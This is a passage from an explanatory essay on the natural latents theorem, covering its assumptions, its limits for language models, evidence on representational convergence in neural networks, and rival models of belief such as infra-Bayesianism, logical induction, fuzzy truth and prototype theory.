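The half-bit result allows stochastic latents, which have a random component, whereas the 2025 theorem uses deterministic latents, which the observations determine. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a fairly good deterministic one does too, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a fatal flaw in the proof in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026 Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error need be at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's, and later work reduced this factor to 96. Even with a factor of 96, an error of 0.01 bits in the stochastic latent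 guarantees almost nothing about the deterministic one for a yes-or-no concept. But numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result much more useful.

### What the proof needs from the agents

*Natural Latents* describes Alice and Bob as Bayesian agents, but the proof never mentions a prior over hypotheses or an update. It needs only the following:

- Each agent has a probability distribution over the observations and its own latent.
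- The agents' distributions over the observations agree.
- The agents divide the observations into the same parts.
- Each agent's latent mediates between those parts, according to that agent's own distribution.

The theorem holds however the agents compute their predictions. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts them with a large neural network. If researchers find activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the bias of Alice's die.

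We can drop the assumption that the agent has beliefs. Suppose a machine reads X₁, stores something about it, and predicts X₂ from what it stored. We can use the actual frequencies of events as the probability distribution. If the machine's predictions are as good as X₁ allows, whatever it stored must mediate between X₁ and X₂, because it has kept everything in X₁ that helps predict X₂. If its average log loss is 0.02 bits higher than the best possible from X₁, the mediation error is at most 0.02 bits. So a good predictor must store enough information to recover any redundant latent, even if it works like the device with two counters.

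But "determines" is a weak condition here, because a machine that stores all of X₁ meets it without having any concepts. The theorem guarantees that someone could compute Alice's latent from the machine's memory, perhaps with great difficulty. It doesn't guarantee that the machine has a separate variable for the latent or uses it.

Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive reason, but no proof, to expect agents to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, and can carry only a little information between them, would therefore tend to represent something close to a natural latent.

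### Agents with incoherent or fragmented beliefs

If someone thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, no probability distribution matches their answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to those answers as they stand.

The exact version of the theorem can hold without probabilities. Suppose that, once we know Bob's latent, every remaining possible value of X₁ is compatible with every remaining possible value of X₂. Alice's latent is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. If we hold X₂ fixed, her latent is the same for every remaining value of X₁, so Bob's latent determines it. An agent with incoherent probabilities could meet this condition if it was at least consistent about what is possible. But a little noise makes almost everything possible, and the approximate version needs actual probabilities.

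If an agent's beliefs are coherent within each setting but conflict between settings, we can apply the theorem to one setting at a time. For example, the manager who distrusts a colleague but still plans around the colleague's report has one distribution when judging the colleague and another when making plans. We could compare someone else's concepts with the manager's concepts under either distribution. The theorem wouldn't connect the manager's two sets of concepts wherever the two distributions make different predictions.

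If we instead averaged an agent's conflicting answers into one coherent distribution, that average would probably agree only roughly with another agent's predictions, and the theorem isn't robust to rough agreement. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A device takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that it copies its input, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit input, while Bob's is empty.

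This shows that one measure of agreement is too weak, but it may not show that ordinary disagreements are dangerous. Alice and Bob would disagree about almost any bet on the device, and watching it work once would resolve their disagreement. Commenters on the post also suggest that realistic agents would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latents. The post shows that one way of constructing latents does give a bound under rough agreement, although the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

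### Different ways of dividing the world

Agents who agree on every prediction can still have different natural latents if they divide the observations differently. In the card example, suppose Bob puts A and B in one part and both copies of C in the other. These parts are independent, so his natural latent is empty. C isn't redundant because the first part doesn't reveal it.

Wentworth and Lorell usually think of the parts as separate in space or time, which gives agents in the same world a reason to divide it similarly. This is plausible for trees and gases but less clear for a legal contract, where there is no obvious way to separate the words on paper from what courts and businesses do about them.

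### Language models trained mostly on text

A language model has a coherent distribution over text, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives a probability for any passage. This is true even if its stated forecasts conflict across conversations. The theorem can therefore apply to two halves of a document. You can tell from either half whether the document is in French or English, so any internal state that keeps everything from the first half that is useful for predicting the second must encode the language.

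The theorem is harder to apply to trees, because the parts that make "tree" a natural latent for a person are things like bark and roots, not sentences about them. For the theorem to apply, the model and the person would have to make the same predictions about what someone will find when examining a plant, and training on text may not ensure that.

The theorem can still apply to agents that were trained differently. A reply under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that agents can learn from different sources, and disagree about other parts of the world, as long as they agree about the parts in question. But a model that predicts much better than people breaks this agreement condition. If it can detect a disease in scans that look normal to every doctor, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the doctors' concepts have counterparts in the model.

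When asked about applications to AI safety, one of Wentworth and Lorell wrote that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused". The two are working on a basic theory of agents for now and leaving practical uses for later.

### When no natural latent exists

Many things that people care about can't be reliably inferred from what they observe. For example, a friend's sincerity may affect both the friend's words and actions, but neither reveals it with much certainty. Sincerity might then mediate between the words and actions without being close to redundant. In that case, another agent could predict both equally well using latents that don't determine sincerity.

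Other concepts fail because they have several levels. Oaks resemble one another more than they resemble pines, so "tree" doesn't mediate between two oaks. Even if we know that both are trees, seeing acorns on one makes acorns on the other more likely. *A summary of condensation* (2026) describes a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat that allows for this by giving each group of observations its own latent. There can be one for all trees, another for oaks and others for individual trees.

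In the ideal case, a single example is enough to work out every latent that applies to it. In that case, if two agents each meet the theory's conditions, one agent's latent for oaks, together with its more general latents, determines the other agent's latent for oaks. Natural latents are the special case with only one shared latent. The theory covers more everyday concepts than natural latents do, but it still requires the agents to have distributions that agree and a common list of observations.

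### Concepts that depend on the people who have them

Some concepts seem to depend on how people learn and what they want. Salt counts as a contaminant in drinking water but not in soup, because people want different things from each. Calling someone "butterfingers" relies on an analogy that an agent without hands might never think of. Perhaps such concepts can only be described accurately as whatever the human learning process produces.

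This is less of a problem for simple visual concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) points out that the early visual areas of many mammals develop similar detectors for edges, because the natural images they all see have the same statistics. These mammals' systems for planning and deciding differ much more.

For "contaminate", one reply is that people are part of the world that other agents predict. What people throw away and what they warn their children about both reflect what they consider contaminated. To predict one from the other accurately, a mind would need to store much of this information, even if it could safely drink salt water itself. This reply works for concepts that show up consistently in human behaviour, but less well for new analogies, since predicting which ones people will understand may require something close to a model of how people think. Knowing what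 people consider contaminated also wouldn't make the mind want to avoid contaminating things.

### Whether networks learn the same representations

*Natural Latents* cites a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues as evidence that concepts converge in practice. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations approach the same statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it.

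Some measures compare how two networks arrange many inputs overall. Wider networks score higher on these measures even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to match well by chance.

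To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to one network so that they no longer matched the other's, and measured how high the scores still went. After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks were still similar in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

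*Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On one measure of overall similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612. The models converged mostly in the layers that process the input, and most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found this measure unreliable without correction, so the exact scores may be unreliable too. Still, the high score for untrained models is a good reason not to treat similarity as evidence that networks have learned the same things.

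These results weaken the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite, but they don't contradict the theorem, which is about information, not geometry. If one network stores A and C and another stores B and C, their representations might look quite different even though both determine C. Conversely, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't show that two networks represent the same things.

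A more direct test would start with a variable that two parts of the input each reveal, such as the language of a document. Researchers could check whether they can recover the variable from the information each network carries forward from the first part, and whether changing the variable in that information alters the network's predictions about the second part. They can't determine either from similarity scores.

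## Other ways to model beliefs and concepts

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* concludes that probabilistic models are "the main game in town", which surprised its writer, who had looked for other ways to model minds. The post allows that hard-wired control systems can be enough for very simple agents, mentions a few exotic mathematical alternatives without discussing them, and invites readers to name a serious rival.

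The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, sorts the alternatives by the Bayesian assumption that each one drops. This table adapts his list and adds infra-Bayesianism and prototypes:

| Bayesian assumption | Approach that drops it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has a single probability for each claim | Infra-Bayesianism and other imprecise probabilities |
| The probabilities obey the axioms at every moment | Logical induction |
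| They change only by Bayes' rule | Radical probabilism |
| Every claim is either true or false | Degrees of truth |
| The agent classifies things by how probable each category is | Prototypes |

The first three approaches still describe beliefs with probabilities, so they are alternatives only to the standard model, in which an agent has one coherent distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule.

### Sets of distributions

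A Bayesian agent divides all its probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If they are all wrong, it may never learn to predict well. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a sequence with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. Laplace's rule assumes that every toss has the same chance of heads. After 31 tosses there have been 21 heads, so the rule gives heads a 67% chance, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. After those, it gives tails a 66% chance, but the next 64 are all heads. The same thing happens with each new run, so the forecasts never improve.

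We could add this pattern to the agent's hypotheses, but no agent can list every pattern. Gelb also points out that an agent can't have a perfect model of a world that contains the agent itself.

Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis about a series of coin tosses might specify that every even-numbered toss lands heads and leave the odd-numbered ones open. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description. The agent works out each option's expected value under the distribution in the set that is worst for that option, then picks the option for which this value is highest.

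Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is either 30% or 80%. It can take 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 on heads, or a ticket that pays $1 on tails:

| Option | Value if heads has a 30% chance | Value if heads has an 80% chance | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads ticket | 30 cents | 80 cents | 30 cents |
| Tails ticket | 70 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents | 40 cents |

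The infra-Bayesian agent takes the 40 cents. A Bayesian who only wanted to maximize expected money never would, whatever their prior, because the expected values of the two tickets always add up to $1, so at least one ticket is worth 50 cents or more. But if the infra-Bayesian agent can secretly toss a fair coin of its own to choose between the tickets, it can guarantee an expected 50 cents. A Bayesian who thinks heads and tails are equally likely would accept that plan too.

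Including every mixture of the two distributions wouldn't change the worst cases, because a mixture's expected values always lie between those of the two distributions, so the agent needs to store only those two. A commenter on *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* sees this as a good reason to use infra-Bayesianism as a computational tool, but doubts the philosophical argument for it.

People sometimes seem to choose this way. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. A Bayesian who preferred it for both colours would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a choice between two urns to motivate decision rules based on sets of distributions.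 However, a Bayesian could also avoid the second urn if they suspected that someone would rig it against whichever colour they chose.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple learning agent that works this way. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent when they gave it a single distribution. In one experiment, agents repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that option also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points.

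When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. But when 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible expected score, while a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior fell only 0.4 points short. So worst-case reasoning protects an agent against a bad prior, but it can lower the agent's expected score considerably if danger is rare.

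It doesn't make inference easy either. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a class of problems that an agent of this kind can learn to handle efficiently, but also showed that several slightly more general classes are NP-hard.

With sets of distributions, an agent's concept could fix some probabilities and leave others open. Someone's concept of trees might fix the chance that a thing with bark has roots, but not the chance that someone will cut it down. The definition of a natural latent would need revising, though, because mixing distributions can destroy independence. Suppose two coins either both always land heads or both always land tails. In each case the tosses are independent, because we already know both results. But in a 50:50 mixture of the two cases, seeing how one coin lands reveals how the other lands. A latent could therefore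 mediate under two distributions but not under a mixture of them.

### Uncertainty about logic

An agent with coherent probabilities has to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it. A statement can't be more probable than something it implies, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10% would be a more sensible probability.

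Garrabrant and his co-authors replace the requirement of coherence with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which the agent will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly proves theorems.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the prices. It is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in time that grows only polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the agent if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The agent meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

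For example, suppose the price of one statement keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents on every swing and never has more than 40 cents at risk. If the swings continue forever, the trader's profits grow without limit. So an agent that meets the criterion must eventually settle on a price, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They use similar arguments to show that the prices it settles on obey the probability axioms. The agent also learns to give distant digits of pi a 10% chance of being 7, provided there is no efficient way to predict them.

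The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A bookie who knows a theorem that the agent doesn't can still win some money from it, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but they call it "ultimately impractical". The criterion is also hard to apply to real agents because it concerns only the long run. Changing an agent's prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether the agent meets it, so no record of a person's beliefs, however long, could show that the person fails.

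Still, logical induction addresses a gap in the Bayesian model of concepts. The manager who stopped trusting a colleague, but still believed the colleague's report, hadn't worked out what followed from the news. A coherent Bayesian would have done so at once, whereas an agent that meets the logical induction criterion can take time to notice. The framework also suits mathematical concepts such as "prime number", which *A Test Suite for Concepts* leaves out. But the theorem about natural latents assumes coherent probabilities, so it would apply to the prices the agent eventually settles on, but perhaps not to its prices on any particular day.

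Radical probabilism, as Ngo describes it, requires an agent's probabilities to be coherent at every moment but allows them to change without new evidence, perhaps because the agent has thought for longer. An agent could move from 2/3 to 0.9 overnight, as long as its probabilities eventually converged.

### Degrees of truth

Ngo's own objection is to the assumption that every claim is either true or false. His examples include:

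- Calling something "large" can be more or less true, depending on its size.
- "There's a grocery store 500 metres from my house" can be roughly true but not exactly true.
- Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. The answer is yes, in the cells of the eggplant. (Ngo takes this example from the writer David Chapman.)

In fuzzy logic, vague claims such as "he is bald" have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which are different from probabilities. If a man is wearing a hat, we might give a probability of 0.5 to his being bald. If he takes it off and has about half his hair, we have nothing left to find out, but "he is bald" might be half true. The numbers also combine differently. The probability that he is both bald and not bald is zero. In the most common form of fuzzy logic, "and" takes the lower of two degrees of truth, so if "he is bald" is half true, "he is both bald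 and not bald" is also half true.

Ngo mainly wants to apply degrees of truth to whole models, rather than adopt fuzzy logic as it stands. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre. But it seems absurd to conclude that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would say instead that the spherical model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat one.

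Wentworth replied in the comments that fuzzy truth values are a step in the wrong direction. The error in "500 metres" is a distance, and knowing that distance is more useful than knowing a degree of truth. Words like "large" and "water" have several meanings, and a listener has to work out which one the speaker intends. A single number for how true the sentence is would leave out how people do this, which is the most interesting part. In a Bayesian model, the intended meaning can be a latent variable that the listener infers from context.

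Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. By then, our descendants might have engineered themselves into a different species or uploaded their minds to computers. If the friend has never considered these possibilities, there may be no fact about whether they would count as extinction. Wentworth replied that a latent variable can remain uncertain even for someone who knows every physical fact. He compared this to the temperature of a gas. In the standard model, the temperature sets the spread of the particles' velocities, so someone who knew every velocity could still only estimate the temperature. With 100 particles, the estimate would be uncertain by about 8%.

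This reply keeps vague concepts within a Bayesian model, but Wentworth accepts that nothing could resolve the remaining uncertainty about what the friend meant. Nobody could settle a bet on it, so it is unclear what would make one probability better than another. A number that measures how well a case fits a word, and that no discovery could change, seems close to what Ngo wants from a degree of truth.

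Ngo also objects that Bayes' rule only helps us choose among hypotheses we already have, whereas most scientific work goes into constructing them. Ngo says that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one usable bit of evidence (enough to rule out half the possibilities) about how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. The objection also applies to models of concepts. Tenenbaum's model of the number game assigns probabilities to 5,083 concepts but doesn't explain how people come up with them. That is a good reason to add an account of how people form concepts, but it doesn't count against using probability to choose among them.

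### Prototypes and directions

A commenter on *Why I'm not a Bayesian* points out that Bayesians usually model categories with blurry boundaries as clusters of similar things. Another commenter doubts that the clusters would match people's categories unless the modeller included how people talk about the things, which would just copy the categories from people.

Psychologists have a similar idea that doesn't require probabilities. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. People see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. According to prototype theory, people store a typical example or a set of typical features, and classify new things by how similar they are to it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later described concepts as regions in a space with dimensions such as size and colour.

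Similarity and probability often give the same answer. Suppose a typical cup is as wide as it is tall, and a typical bowl is three times as wide as it is tall. A dish that is 1.8 times as wide as it is tall is closer to the typical cup, so a simple prototype model classifies it as a cup. Now suppose that cups and bowls are equally common and that both vary around their typical shapes in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The Bayesian odds that the dish is a cup are:

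exp((1.2² − 0.8²) / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 5 to 1

When the categories are equally common and equally varied, the category with the nearest prototype is always the most probable. But if we learn that the dish came from a shelf with ten times as many bowls as cups, the Bayesian odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a bowl, although the dish is still more similar to a cup.

Prototype models compete with Bayesian ones, and sometimes they fit people's judgments better. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller, so people who judge probability by similarity should commit the conjunction fallacy. This is roughly how Tversky and Kahneman explained the fallacy. Their explanation also fits the finding that people make fewer errors when the added detail is "owns a pair of black shoes", because that doesn't make a bank teller more like Linda.

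Prototype models do worse in the number game. The average of 16, 8, 2 and 64 is 22.5, and 18 is much closer to that than 64 is, yet people think 18 is unlikely to belong. A prototype model could avoid this mistake by using "power of two" as a feature, but it would then need to explain why people choose that feature.

Researchers who study neural networks often describe a concept as a direction in the space of a network's activations. The further the activations lie along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept. This describes how the network stores a quantity, but not what the quantity means. In the small common-cause networks, position along the belief direction, after rescaling, roughly tracked the log odds. In such cases, as in belief-state geometry, the network implements a probabilistic model through these directions or regions.

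A direction for "ball" might instead measure how similar something is to a typical ball. Researchers could test this by showing the network a clear picture of a rugby ball. The value along the direction should be near its maximum if it represents the probability that the object is a ball, but lower if it represents similarity to a typical ball.

*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that accounts of how brains or networks store information address a different problem from Wentworth's probabilistic models. That seems right for directions, since we can infer little about behaviour from them until we know what they represent. It is less convincing for prototypes, because they predict different judgements from the probabilistic models.

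### Whether Bayesian tools are indispensable

Ngo had earlier criticized the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal that all good thinking approximates, in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He compared the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine consisting only of a gigantic look-up table. If the table contained the best action for every possible series of inputs over the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly, but we wouldn't learn much about thinking by studying it. Similarly, an ideal Bayesian would have to simulate every possible universe, which is nothing like what people do when they think.

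One commenter compared the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the theoretical engine that sets the upper limit on efficiency. Knowing the ideal can help people find faults in their own reasoning, although the equations alone don't improve it, just as they don't improve a car's engine.

Another commenter described a company's spelling checker that combined a prior with evidence, although nobody working on it had realized this. Once the commenter recognized the calculation, they questioned two exponents that differed for no good reason. The engineers had chosen them using test data that overlapped with the training data, and fixing this improved the checker. This is a good example of how Bayesian ideas can help with a program that already contains a Bayesian calculation, but a mind might not contain one.

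A third commenter wouldn't know how to start modelling agents without Bayesian tools. They consider game-theoretic ideas such as social dilemmas and costly signals indispensable, and think these ideas can't be stated precisely without a formal model of beliefs and preferences. In their view, critics should debate particular uses of Bayesian models instead of rejecting the whole approach.

Ngo agreed that the ideas seem indispensable, but not that we need to state them crisply. He doubted that Bayesianism gives much insight into human cognition or advanced AI. He compared studying "boundedly rational" agents through an unbounded ideal to studying animals through a model that treats them all as infinitely large. He suggested that people might be relying on Bayesian tools only because they have nothing better.

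Costly signalling gives some support to both sides. Suppose half of all job applicants are able, and 90% of the able ones finish a difficult course, compared with 30% of the others. By Bayes' rule, an employer who sees the certificate should be 75% confident that the applicant is able. This helps explain why able people might take the course even if it teaches them nothing. The explanation works as long as employers respond to the certificate about this strongly, even if they only keep count of how past employees turned out. But to predict how soon employers would stop trusting the certificate if the course became easier, we would need to know what they keep track of and how they revise it.
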